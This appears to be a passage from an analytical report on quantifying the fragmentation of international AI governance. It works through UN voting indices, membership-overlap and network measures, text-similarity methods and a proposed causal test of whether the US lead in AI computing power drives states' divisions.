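An agreement index describes a single vote, so it can fall because governments have changed their minds or because the text is more divisive. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten developed a way to separate the two causes. They use the General Assembly's whole voting record to estimate each country's "ideal point", its position on a scale, for each year.

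A simplified version, which ignores abstentions, gives the probability that a country votes yes as

P(yes) = Φ(b(c − θ))

θ is the country's position, with higher values closer to the United States, and *c* is the point on the scale where a country would be equally likely to vote yes or no. The value *b* is how sharply the text divides countries, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a country sits at 1 and *b* is 1. If a mild AI resolution has its dividing point at 2, the country votes yes with a probability of 84%. If next year's stronger resolution has its dividing point at 0, the probability is 16%. The country will probably switch from yes to no although its position has not moved.

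Bailey and his co-authors use resolutions that return in the same words year after year to separate changes in a country's position from changes in the text. If a country votes differently on the same text, its position has changed. The military AI resolution is a poor candidate because the 2025 version added three days of talks to the 2024 one. A better candidate is the First Committee's recurring text on environmental standards in disarmament agreements. The committee approved it without a vote in 2024, according to the United Nations, and the United States cast the only vote against it a year later, which suggests that the US position had changed.

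Ideal points work less well for AI alone, because there have been few votes on AI so far. Votes on separate paragraphs add some detail, such as the 14 that the committee held on the military AI resolution in 2025. China supported all 14 paragraphs. The United States opposed eight, abstained on five and supported one, while Russia opposed eight and abstained on six. The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution as a whole but cast the same vote on only seven paragraphs, which suggests that their objections were partly different. However, the 14 votes are not independent of one another, because they were all on the same text on the same afternoon.

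A single scale also has trouble when the United States and Russia both oppose a text that most countries support. The two usually sit far apart in UN voting, with most countries between them. The formula only allows support to rise or fall along the scale, so the model would have to treat either the American or the Russian vote as unlikely.

### Weighting votes by capability

The measures so far give the country with most of the world's AI computing power the same weight as any other. For a question about concentrated capability, it is useful to know how much of the technology belongs to countries that accept a norm. Capability-weighted coverage is a simple way to calculate this. It is not an established index but a construction for this purpose:

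Coverage = sum of the capability shares of all countries that support the norm

The result depends on which capability shares it uses. These could come from the list of notable models from 2025, on which the United States has 50 of 89, China 31 (including Hong Kong), South Korea 5, and Canada, France and Britain 1 each. They could also come from the computing power added since 2022, of which 72% is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If the shares stay the same for every vote, any change in the result comes from the voting.

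In 2025 every country on the list of models except the United States voted for the military AI resolution in committee, so coverage was 39/89, or 44%. The range for computing power is wider because the 18% outside the United States and China isn't broken down by country. The lower figure counts only China's share, and the higher one adds the full 18%. The 2024 calculation assumes that China and the other model-producing countries voted yes, since none of them is recorded as voting no or abstaining.

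| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | Agreement index | Coverage by models | Coverage by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee, 2024 | 165–2–6 | 0.93 | about 100% | 82–100% |
| Military AI, committee, 2025 | 163–5–5 | 0.91 | 44% | 10–28% |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167–5–5 | 0.92 | 44% | 10–28% |
| Members of the UN panel, 2026 | 117–2–2 | 0.95 | at most 44% | 10–28% |
| Russia's draft, committee, 2026 | 79–57–42 | 0.17 | 35–40% | 10–28% |

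One country's change of vote lowers coverage by 56 percentage points when measured by models and by 72 when measured by computing power. In the last two rows, the votes on the panel and on Russia's draft differ sharply on the agreement index but have similar coverage, because the United States opposed both. With the United States opposed, a rule on training large models would reach roughly the same small share of the world's computing power whether 117 governments supported it or 79.

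Coverage also has serious faults. It gives almost no weight to most of the world's countries, whose people also have to live with AI, and it is nearly useless for detecting a dispute among countries other than the United States and China. If every government in Africa and Latin America turned against a text, coverage by models would not change. A government's vote for a non-binding text also places no duty on its companies, so coverage does not measure compliance.

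A bigger problem arises when coverage is used to test whether concentration causes fragmentation, because the formula for coverage already includes concentration. Suppose the American share of computing power fell from 72% to 40% while every country kept voting as it did in 2025. Maximum coverage would rise from 28% to 60%, although no government had changed its vote. Comparing coverage with concentration would then show a strong relationship, but the formula itself would have produced it. Coverage is a good measure of how much a refusal matters, but the agreement index or a country's own voting record is safer for testing why countries refuse.

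### Shared members

To see whether two institutions divide the world between them, one can compare their member lists. The Jaccard index is the number of members they share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. When 29 countries had signed the agreement for China's WAICO, Kazakhstan was the only one known to belong also to the American-led Pax Silica, with its 24 members:

1 / (29 + 24 − 1) ≈ 0.02

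With WAICO's later total of 38 signatories, the figure is 1/61, which is still about 0.02. On a scale from 0 for separate lists to 1 for identical ones, this looks like a world in two halves. But two short lists drawn from 193 countries would not share many members anyway. If countries had joined both at random, the expected number in common would have been

29 × 24 / 193 ≈ 3.6

In mid-July, the probability of sharing one member or none would have been about 9%, so the low overlap could still have been due to chance. With 38 signatories, the expected number of shared members is 4.7, and the probability of sharing one or none is about 3%.

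The European Union complicates this, because it belongs to Pax Silica but is not a UN member state. If the Union is left out, and assuming the other 23 members are all UN members, the expected overlap with WAICO's 38 is 4.5 and the probability is again about 3%. If its signature counts for all 27 of its members, Pax Silica covers up to 48 countries, the expected overlap is about 9, and the probability falls below 0.1%. Counting all 27 seems too generous, since the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence did not count a country as taking part just because it belonged to the Union.

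Comparison with chance is a weak test because Japan was always more likely than Cuba to join an American supply-chain partnership. A fairer comparison would count only the countries that had something to gain from both groupings. Choosing those countries would require judgement, so the result would be less clear-cut but more relevant.

The Jaccard index also gives low scores to institutions that don't compete. All 38 WAICO signatories belong to the UN, yet the index for the two organisations is 38/193, or 0.20, because the UN has many more members.

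With more than two institutions, researchers often turn to network modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced. The procedure is to draw a link between any two countries that share an institution, sort the countries into groups, and compare the links inside each group with the number one would expect if the same links were scattered at random:

Q = Σ (links inside the group / all links − (link ends in the group / all link ends)²)

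Seven countries are enough for an example. The United States, Japan, India and Kazakhstan belong to Pax Silica, and China, Russia, Brazil and Kazakhstan to WAICO. Each set of four has six links, making 12 links and 24 link ends. With Kazakhstan in the American group, 15 of the link ends are there and 9 in the Chinese group:

Q = 6/12 − (15/24)² + 3/12 − (9/24)² ≈ 0.22

If Washington made Kazakhstan choose and it left WAICO, three links would disappear and Q would double:

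Q = 6/9 − (12/18)² + 3/9 − (6/18)² ≈ 0.44

The maximum for two groups is 0.5. In this small sample, the exit of Kazakhstan, which has double membership, would therefore turn a loosely divided network into an almost completely divided one.

The result depends on which institutions are counted, as it did with the participation count. Adding the UN dialogue, to which all seven countries belong, gives every pair one more link and lowers the original Q from 0.22 to 0.03, even though nothing about Pax Silica or WAICO has changed. An analyst can therefore favor a finding of blocs by leaving out universal bodies, or of unity by including them. Software that searches for the best grouping also tends to find some groups in a completely random network, so a score above 0 is weak evidence unless it is compared with what chance would produce.

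### Comparing what the rules say

None of these numbers measures the content of rules, so countries that never vote together could have identical laws. Researchers increasingly use software to sort policy documents by subject because there are hundreds to compare.

In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) studied eight European Union documents, from the 2019 ethics guidelines to the code of practice for general-purpose models. They split each document into sentences. A program called BERTopic then turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, and grouped sentences with similar embeddings into clusters. As a check, a legal researcher also coded two of the documents by hand.

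The program found 227 clusters. About 14% were too incoherent to interpret, and the researchers sorted the rest into 100 themes. Before the AI Act, the documents were mostly about ethics, data and risks to vulnerable people. Later ones were more about enforcement, documentation and who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. Attention to the environment and the future of work declined. Some of this change comes from the kind of document. An expert group wrote the early guidelines, while the later texts are a law and the rules for applying it, and that difference alone would be expected to shift the focus from ethics to enforcement.

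In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, the same team (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) widened the comparison to 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. They hand-coded six of the documents, applied topic modelling to all 13, and arranged the resulting 157 concepts into ten themes. The sample is the weak point for studying fragmentation. Eight of the 13 documents come from EU bodies, so any agreement across the sample is partly agreement within the EU, and none is a national law from the United States or China. The team's 2025 paper cites a study by Wang and colleagues that compared Chinese, European and American policies and found significant differences in their priorities.

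Another method is to score policies against criteria chosen in advance. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score each policy on how much it emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. These scores could be used to compare two countries' laws. Carvão and colleagues note that the scores measure emphasis, not whether a policy works. They also warn against simply asking a commercial language model for the scores, because the answers vary with the model and the prompt.

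All these methods can mistake opposite rules for similar ones. A common measure of similarity, the cosine, treats each text as a list of word counts. If no word occurs twice in either text, it is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word totals. Take these invented rules:

- **Rule A:** "A developer must disclose training data to the regulator."
- **Rule B:** "A developer must not disclose training data to the regulator."
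- **Rule C:** "Firms shall give authorities the material used to build a model."

All nine words in rule A also appear in rule B, which has ten, so their similarity is 9/√90, or 0.95. Rules A and C share only "a", "to" and "the", so their similarity is 3/√99, or 0.30. Yet A and C impose much the same duty, and nobody can obey both A and B. Embeddings would do much better with A and C because they can match synonyms. They are less reliable with A and B because a sentence and its negation are usually about the same subject and often have similar embeddings.

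Countries can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, and noted that terms such as fairness, safety and transparency had no agreed definitions. A Chinese rule for "safe" chatbots may be partly about political speech, whereas a British one may be about biological weapons. Similar wording does not guarantee political agreement either. The United States voted against Russia's 2026 draft, even though the draft's language on human rights closely resembles that of the American resolution of 2024.

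Text comparison is still useful for finding passages worth reading. A lawyer comparing a thousand provisions can start with the pairs the software flags as similar, then check whether they require the same thing.

### Counting duties that clash

Fragmentation is most serious for a company when obeying one country's law means breaking another's. Researchers can find these conflicts by dividing each law into separate duties, recording who must do or avoid what, and looking for pairs of duties in which one country requires what the other forbids. The conflict rate is the share of pairs on the same subject that conflict.

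Different rules often don't clash. A developer whose model falls between the European and South Korean thresholds for training compute has duties in Europe that it lacks in Korea, but it can obey both laws. Three invented pairs show the range of possibilities:

| Country A | Country B | Can a developer obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious accidents within 15 days | Report them within 3 days | Yes, by reporting within 3 days |
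| Keep users' records for six months | Delete users' records after 30 days | Only by storing each country's records separately |
| Give the regulator a copy of the model's weights on request | Never give the weights to a foreign government | No |

Two of the three pairs clash, so the rate is 67%. If the developer can store the records separately, only the clash over weights remains and the rate is 33%. The lower rate is closer to real fragmentation, because keeping separate records costs money but doesn't force a company to break a law or leave a country.

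This method is slow but feasible, at least for now. The survey of twenty middle powers by Schwab and colleagues found only 85 binding provisions. A lawyer comparing every provision with every other would have at most 3,570 pairs to check, and most would concern unrelated subjects. But the survey leaves out the United States and China, whose laws are more likely than most to clash, and nobody seems to have done the comparison for those two.

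A count also gives a trivial clash over paperwork the same weight as one over access to a model, and its usefulness depends on how well the laws are enforced. It misses disagreements over norms that no country has yet made into law. The dispute over autonomous weapons would score zero, because no treaty on them imposes duties that another treaty could contradict.

### A small set of yearly indicators

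Five figures would be enough to follow these divisions over time, provided whoever compiles them fixes the list of institutions and votes in advance:

| Indicator | Starting value | Sign of more fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of UN members in none of the seven initiatives | 61% in 2024 | A rise |
| Agreement index for the committee vote on military AI | 0.91 in 2025 | A fall |
| Coverage of the same vote by models, at 2025 shares | 44% in 2025 | A fall |
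| Members shared by Pax Silica and WAICO, against the number expected by chance | 1 against about 4.5 in late 2026 | A lower ratio |
| Binding duties on developers that clash and that separate versions cannot reconcile | No count yet | A rise |

The seven initiatives will need replacing as they age, and the old and new lists should overlap for a year so that the effect of changing the sample is not mistaken for a real change in fragmentation. The agreement index also requires the full result of each vote. Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states, or 84% of the UN's members, in favour of the autonomous weapons resolution in October 2026, but calculating the index also requires the number of noes and abstentions.

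Combining the five measures into one score would lose most of their value. The average of an agreement index of 0.91 and coverage of 0.44 is about 0.68, which could equally describe moderate disagreement among all countries. Reported separately, the two figures suggest that nearly every government agrees but the one with the most AI does not. If the index fell while coverage stayed the same, the dispute would be among countries with little AI. If the two groupings continued to share almost no members but their laws never conflicted, they would look more like groups with different purposes than rival regimes.

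The General Assembly is due to vote on Russia's draft in December 2026. The result will give a new value for the agreement index, but a small change from the committee vote's 0.17 would mean little. In the 2025 vote on military AI, four more delegations took part in the second stage than in the first, and the index rose slightly, though no country is known to have changed its position.

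## Is concentrated capability the cause of the division?

If concentrated capability divides states over AI, their disagreements should grow after the American lead grows, and should be worst on the subjects where the lead is largest. The evidence has to come from such comparisons because nobody can rerun the past three years with the world's chips spread more evenly. There should also be evidence that either the United States refuses common rules because it can do without them, or other states write their own because they fear depending on it.

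Several other explanations predict many of the same votes. A comparison is only useful if concentration and its rivals predict different results.

### One lead, two policies

A lead in computing power does not by itself determine a government's policy. The United States had about the same lead in 2024, when it supported a UN resolution on military AI, as in 2025, when it opposed the next one after Trump had replaced Biden as president. Party alone does not explain the change either, because Trump's first administration joined the other OECD members in adopting their AI principles in 2019.

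American votes at the UN depend heavily on who is president on other subjects too. Political scientist Erik Voeten's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (Good Authority, 2026) checks whether countries change their vote when the same resolution returns. The United States switched four votes in 2018 and three in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed five of these seven in 2021. The United States switched twelve votes in 2025, more than in any earlier year, while 104 countries switched none.

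A defender of the claim can reply that politics decides whether a government wants to refuse common rules, and the lead decides whether it can afford to. In the outside-option model, this means adding a term *h* for how much the government dislikes international rules. The leader then refuses if

aL + h > G − K

Suppose common rules are worth 5 to the leader and *a* is 6. At a lead of 0.62, a government with no dislike of international rules (*h* = 0) would get 3.7 by refusing, which is less than 5, so it would join. A government with an *h* of 2 would get 5.7 and stay out. If the lead were only 0.22, the second government would get 3.3 by refusing, so it would join too. In this example, the refusal would require both the larger lead and the change of government.

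This is a good reply, but UN votes cannot test it. Almost any government can vote against a non-binding text with little consequence, and Burundi and Paraguay have both done so. Refusing a binding agreement that came with market access or shared technology would mean losing those benefits, but no such agreement on AI has been offered. The United States has made more consequential refusals elsewhere. In January 2026 Trump authorised its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, conventions and treaties, according to News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026). A country with a huge economy and army may be able to withstand the consequences of such withdrawals whether or not it leads in AI.

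The lead could also affect what the government wants. Klare connects the American vote on military AI with technology industry leaders, who claim that even mild international controls would threaten their work on advanced models. If the companies with the most to lose from controls are American and have influence in Washington, politics and the lead are not fully separate causes. But those companies had much the same interests in 2024, so this would explain the vote only if their influence had grown since then.

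### American votes where the United States has no lead

If the United States opposes AI texts because it leads in AI, it should oppose them more often than texts on subjects where it has no lead. On 26 August 2025, however, it let the text on the AI panel pass and cast the only vote against a text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States. According to the United Nations, the American delegate said that such cooperation duplicated the UN's own efforts and distracted it from peace and security. A late compromise may have made the AI text easier to accept, so the contrast is only weak evidence that the American lead doesn't explain the opposition.

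A text on consumer products is a closer match, because it too sets out non-binding principles for keeping people safe from what companies sell. The Second Committee approved it on 12 November 2025 by 171 votes to 2, with one abstention. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) names the United States and Israel as the two opponents. Paraguay abstained, then voted no with them in the full Assembly. China, which manufactures more of the world's consumer goods than any other country, voted for the principles.

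Texts that return every year allow a better comparison because their subject stays the same. The table uses totals from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025) and *UN General Assembly, 80th session* (2026). The names of those opposed to the development texts come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*.

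| Text in the full Assembly | December 2024 | December 2025 | Against in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of the climate | No vote | 181–1–0 | United States |
| Disaster risk reduction | No vote | 181–1–0 | United States |
| Desertification | No vote | 181–1–0 | United States |
| Farming and food security | No vote | 180–1–2 | United States |
| Investment for development | No vote | 181–2–0 | Argentina, United States |
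| Information technology for development | No vote | 181–2–1 | Argentina, United States |
| Military AI | 159–2–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States opposed all six development texts in 2025, none of which had gone to a vote a year earlier. It also turned against both returning texts on military AI and autonomous weapons. On this evidence, its opposition rose just as much on subjects where it had no technological advantage to protect.

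Votes also became more common across the General Assembly as a whole. In December 2024 the Assembly voted on 8 of the 39 texts from its Second Committee, and a year later it voted on all 41. For the whole of 2024, the US State Department counted votes on 95 of 342 texts, or 28%, in a report reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library. That was close to the usual number, which IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, puts at about 90 a year. News Arena India reports 187 votes in 2025, with the United States voting no in 170 of them and standing alone in 43. One delegation, very probably the American one, voted against World Horse Day.

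News Arena India took these counts from a Japanese broadcaster, and its claim that the United States opposed nothing in 2024 is certainly wrong. If the figures for 2025 are about right, however, the American votes on AI need no special explanation. The Assembly held three votes on AI and autonomous weapons that December, and the United States opposed all three. A government that voted no 91% of the time, regardless of subject, would do that about three times in four:

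(170 / 187)³ ≈ 0.75

Texts that pass without a vote should also count. The United States opposed three of the five texts (60%) on AI or autonomous weapons that the Assembly adopted in 2025 after Trump took office. It opposed at most 57% of the more than 300 texts on all subjects.

The United States did not oppose everything. It told the Assembly that it was "not walking away from the multilateral system", according to Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), and the Assembly still adopted its legal committee's texts without a vote that December. The Assembly also adopted two texts on digital subjects without a vote, one on the security of information technology and one on the results of the UN's internet summits. American companies lead in both fields, so a lead does not automatically make the United States call for a vote.

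One weakness of the comparison is that a government can cast the same vote for different reasons. American diplomats dismissed many social and development texts as a "globalist wish list", but objected to the military AI resolution because it might lead to central control of a critical technology. The second objection suggests that the United States has something to protect. But because it is voting against almost everything, nobody can tell whether that objection alone would have led it to vote no.

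### Rivalry, political systems and older disputes

A general turn against the UN explains why the United States stood apart in 2025, but not why China founded WAICO or why 57 governments opposed Russia's draft in November 2026.

The effects of concentration are easy to confuse with those of rivalry with China, because both can lead the United States to refuse rules that would help China catch up. The difference should show as the US lead shrinks. The United States should become more willing to accept common rules if it had refused them because it could do without them, but less willing if it had refused them for fear of being overtaken.

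In an opinion article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026), a Fudan University scholar writes that American officials see losing technological dominance as the greatest danger from AI, followed by competitors obtaining advanced technology. This description serves China's interests, but it is consistent with Trump's talk of a race. The timing also fits rivalry slightly better than concentration as an explanation for the division, since American policy hardened in 2025, just as Chinese models were drawing level. However, Trump returned to office that January, so the change of administration could also explain the harder policy.

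Political systems don't explain the votes well. On military AI, the United States voted with Russia and North Korea and against nearly all other democracies. Brazil, India and Mexico, all democracies, supported Russia's draft alongside China and Iran. A country's political system probably affects its domestic law, such as China's limits on what chatbots may produce, more than its votes at the UN.

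Old disputes between richer and poorer countries explain the November 2026 vote much better. Almost exactly a year earlier, the European Union proposed an amendment to a text on international trade in the same committee, and lost by 103 votes to 54. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and all 27 EU members voted for the amendment and later opposed the Russian draft on AI. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar voted against the amendment and later supported the draft. Among the countries that reports named as opposing the draft, only Paraguay had voted against the trade amendment.

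These countries were also arguing about access to technology long before the United States led in AI. From 1976 to 1985 they negotiated over a UN code of conduct on technology transfer and failed to agree. American, European and Japanese companies all had technology that poorer countries wanted. Such a dispute requires a group of owners and a larger group of would-be users, but not a single leader. A country's rank in AI is also a poor predictor of how it votes. China ranks second and votes with the countries that want access, while many European countries with no leading developer vote against them.

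| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|
| American lead | Trump's reason for not sharing AI with China | American support for the military AI text in 2024 |
| Change of president | The American reversal in 2025 | American acceptance of the UN panel that August |
| General turn against the UN | Votes against texts on AI, food and disasters alike | American efforts to build Pax Silica |
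| Rivalry with China | Chip controls and the draft letter about WAICO | The two countries' support for each other's resolutions in 2024 |
| Political systems | Disputes over censorship | The American vote with Russia and North Korea |
| Richer against poorer countries | The 79 to 57 vote on Russia's draft | The nearly unanimous votes on military AI |

Concentration could still explain why access to chips has become urgent and why a decision in Washington matters so much more than one in Ottawa. But states divide in much the same way over trade and debt, so the finding that they disagree most about access does not show that the American lead causes the division.

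### When division changes the lead

Division may also cause concentration. China's 10% share of recently added computing power is partly a result of American export controls, which are themselves a result of the division. If the controls shifted ten percentage points from China to the United States, then without them the American share would be 62%, China's would be 20%, and the American lead would be 0.42 instead of 0.62. In the original outside-option model, that would move the United States from above the tipping point of 0.5 to below it.

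Being shut out can also make a country try harder to catch up, as European governments did with the Ariane rocket. American chip controls seem to be widening the gap in chips for now, since Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, but they may be helping to narrow the gap in models. The chip shortage has probably given Chinese developers more reason to save computing power, and their models have nearly caught up, though they might have done so anyway.

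A study that only checked whether the US lead in AI and the division over governance rise together could overstate or understate the lead's effect. If chip export controls widen the lead, the two will rise together even if the lead has no effect on diplomacy. If the controls push China to catch up, a real effect of the lead could disappear from the figures. Rivalry with China also complicates the comparison, because it gives Washington a reason both to restrict chips and to avoid common rules.

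One way around this problem is to look for changes in the American lead that nobody chose. A fire or an earthquake at a Taiwanese factory would reduce the supply of chips for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, and it would change the lead if the United States and China lost different shares of their supply. If American negotiators became more willing to accept common rules after an event that shrank the lead, or less willing after one that widened it, that would be much better evidence for the claim than the votes so far. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan would not be a suitable test, because it would also transform relations between the United States and China.

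### A study that could decide the matter

A good test would include technologies led by countries other than the United States. China refines nearly all of the world's gallium and most of its rare earths. If leading in a technology makes a government resist common rules, China should resist UN rules on trade in refined minerals more than rules on AI, and the United States should resist rules on AI more.

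Invented figures show how the comparison would work:

| | Texts on AI opposed | Texts on minerals opposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| China | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

The American figures are both high because the government opposes most UN texts, but this general attitude disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the Chinese difference from the American one then removes whatever makes AI more or less divisive for everybody. What remains is 10 − (−20) = 30 points, the extent to which each country opposes rules more where it leads. With many countries, subjects and years, a researcher could estimate the same thing with a regression:

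opposition(c, s, t) = β × lead(c, s, t − 1) + m(c, t) + d(s, t) + error

Here *c* is the country, *s* the subject and *t* the year. *m* covers how much a government opposes everything that year, and *d* covers how divisive the subject is for everyone. The number of interest is *β*, the effect of the lead. The lead is measured the year before the vote, so the vote cannot have caused it, although governments might still restrict exports because they expect a later quarrel.

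The researcher should measure the outcome with votes on recurring texts and, wherever possible, decisions about binding rules, which are harder to refuse. Capability-weighted coverage would not work because it already includes the lead. Testing the other half of the claim, that states respond to a leader by building rival rules, requires a second outcome, such as the number of governments that accept duties in a new institution that conflict with those of an older one. The researcher should choose the subjects and texts before looking at the results, because it would be easy to find a few votes that supported either answer.

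Some results would count heavily against the claim:

- *β* is close to zero, so governments are no more opposed to common rules on the subjects they lead.
- A later American president returns to supporting UN texts in general and accepts binding AI rules as well, with the lead unchanged.
- China catches up in computing power, and states remain as divided as before.

The claim would gain support if the United States, under its next president, again voted for texts on food and disasters but still refused limits on AI. It would gain more support if the same president became more willing to accept those limits as the American lead in AI shrank.

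There has been too little variation so far to say much about whether concentrated capability causes the division. The United States has led throughout, its lead in computing power has changed little, and its most important policy shift came at about the same time as a new president and the arrival of Chinese models at the frontier. More votes by the same governments in the same year would not separate these causes. The historical cases help only a little, because they include just one complete monopoly.

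There are also few UN votes on AI. Suppose the United States keeps opposing 57% of UN texts in general, and its lead in AI raises that figure to 77% for AI texts. A researcher would need about 44 AI texts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At the 2025 rate of five a year, that would take almost nine years, and longer in practice because one government's votes are not independent of each other. The presidential term that begins in January 2029 may offer an earlier test, but only if the new president has a different attitude to the UN and the American lead has not changed much by then.
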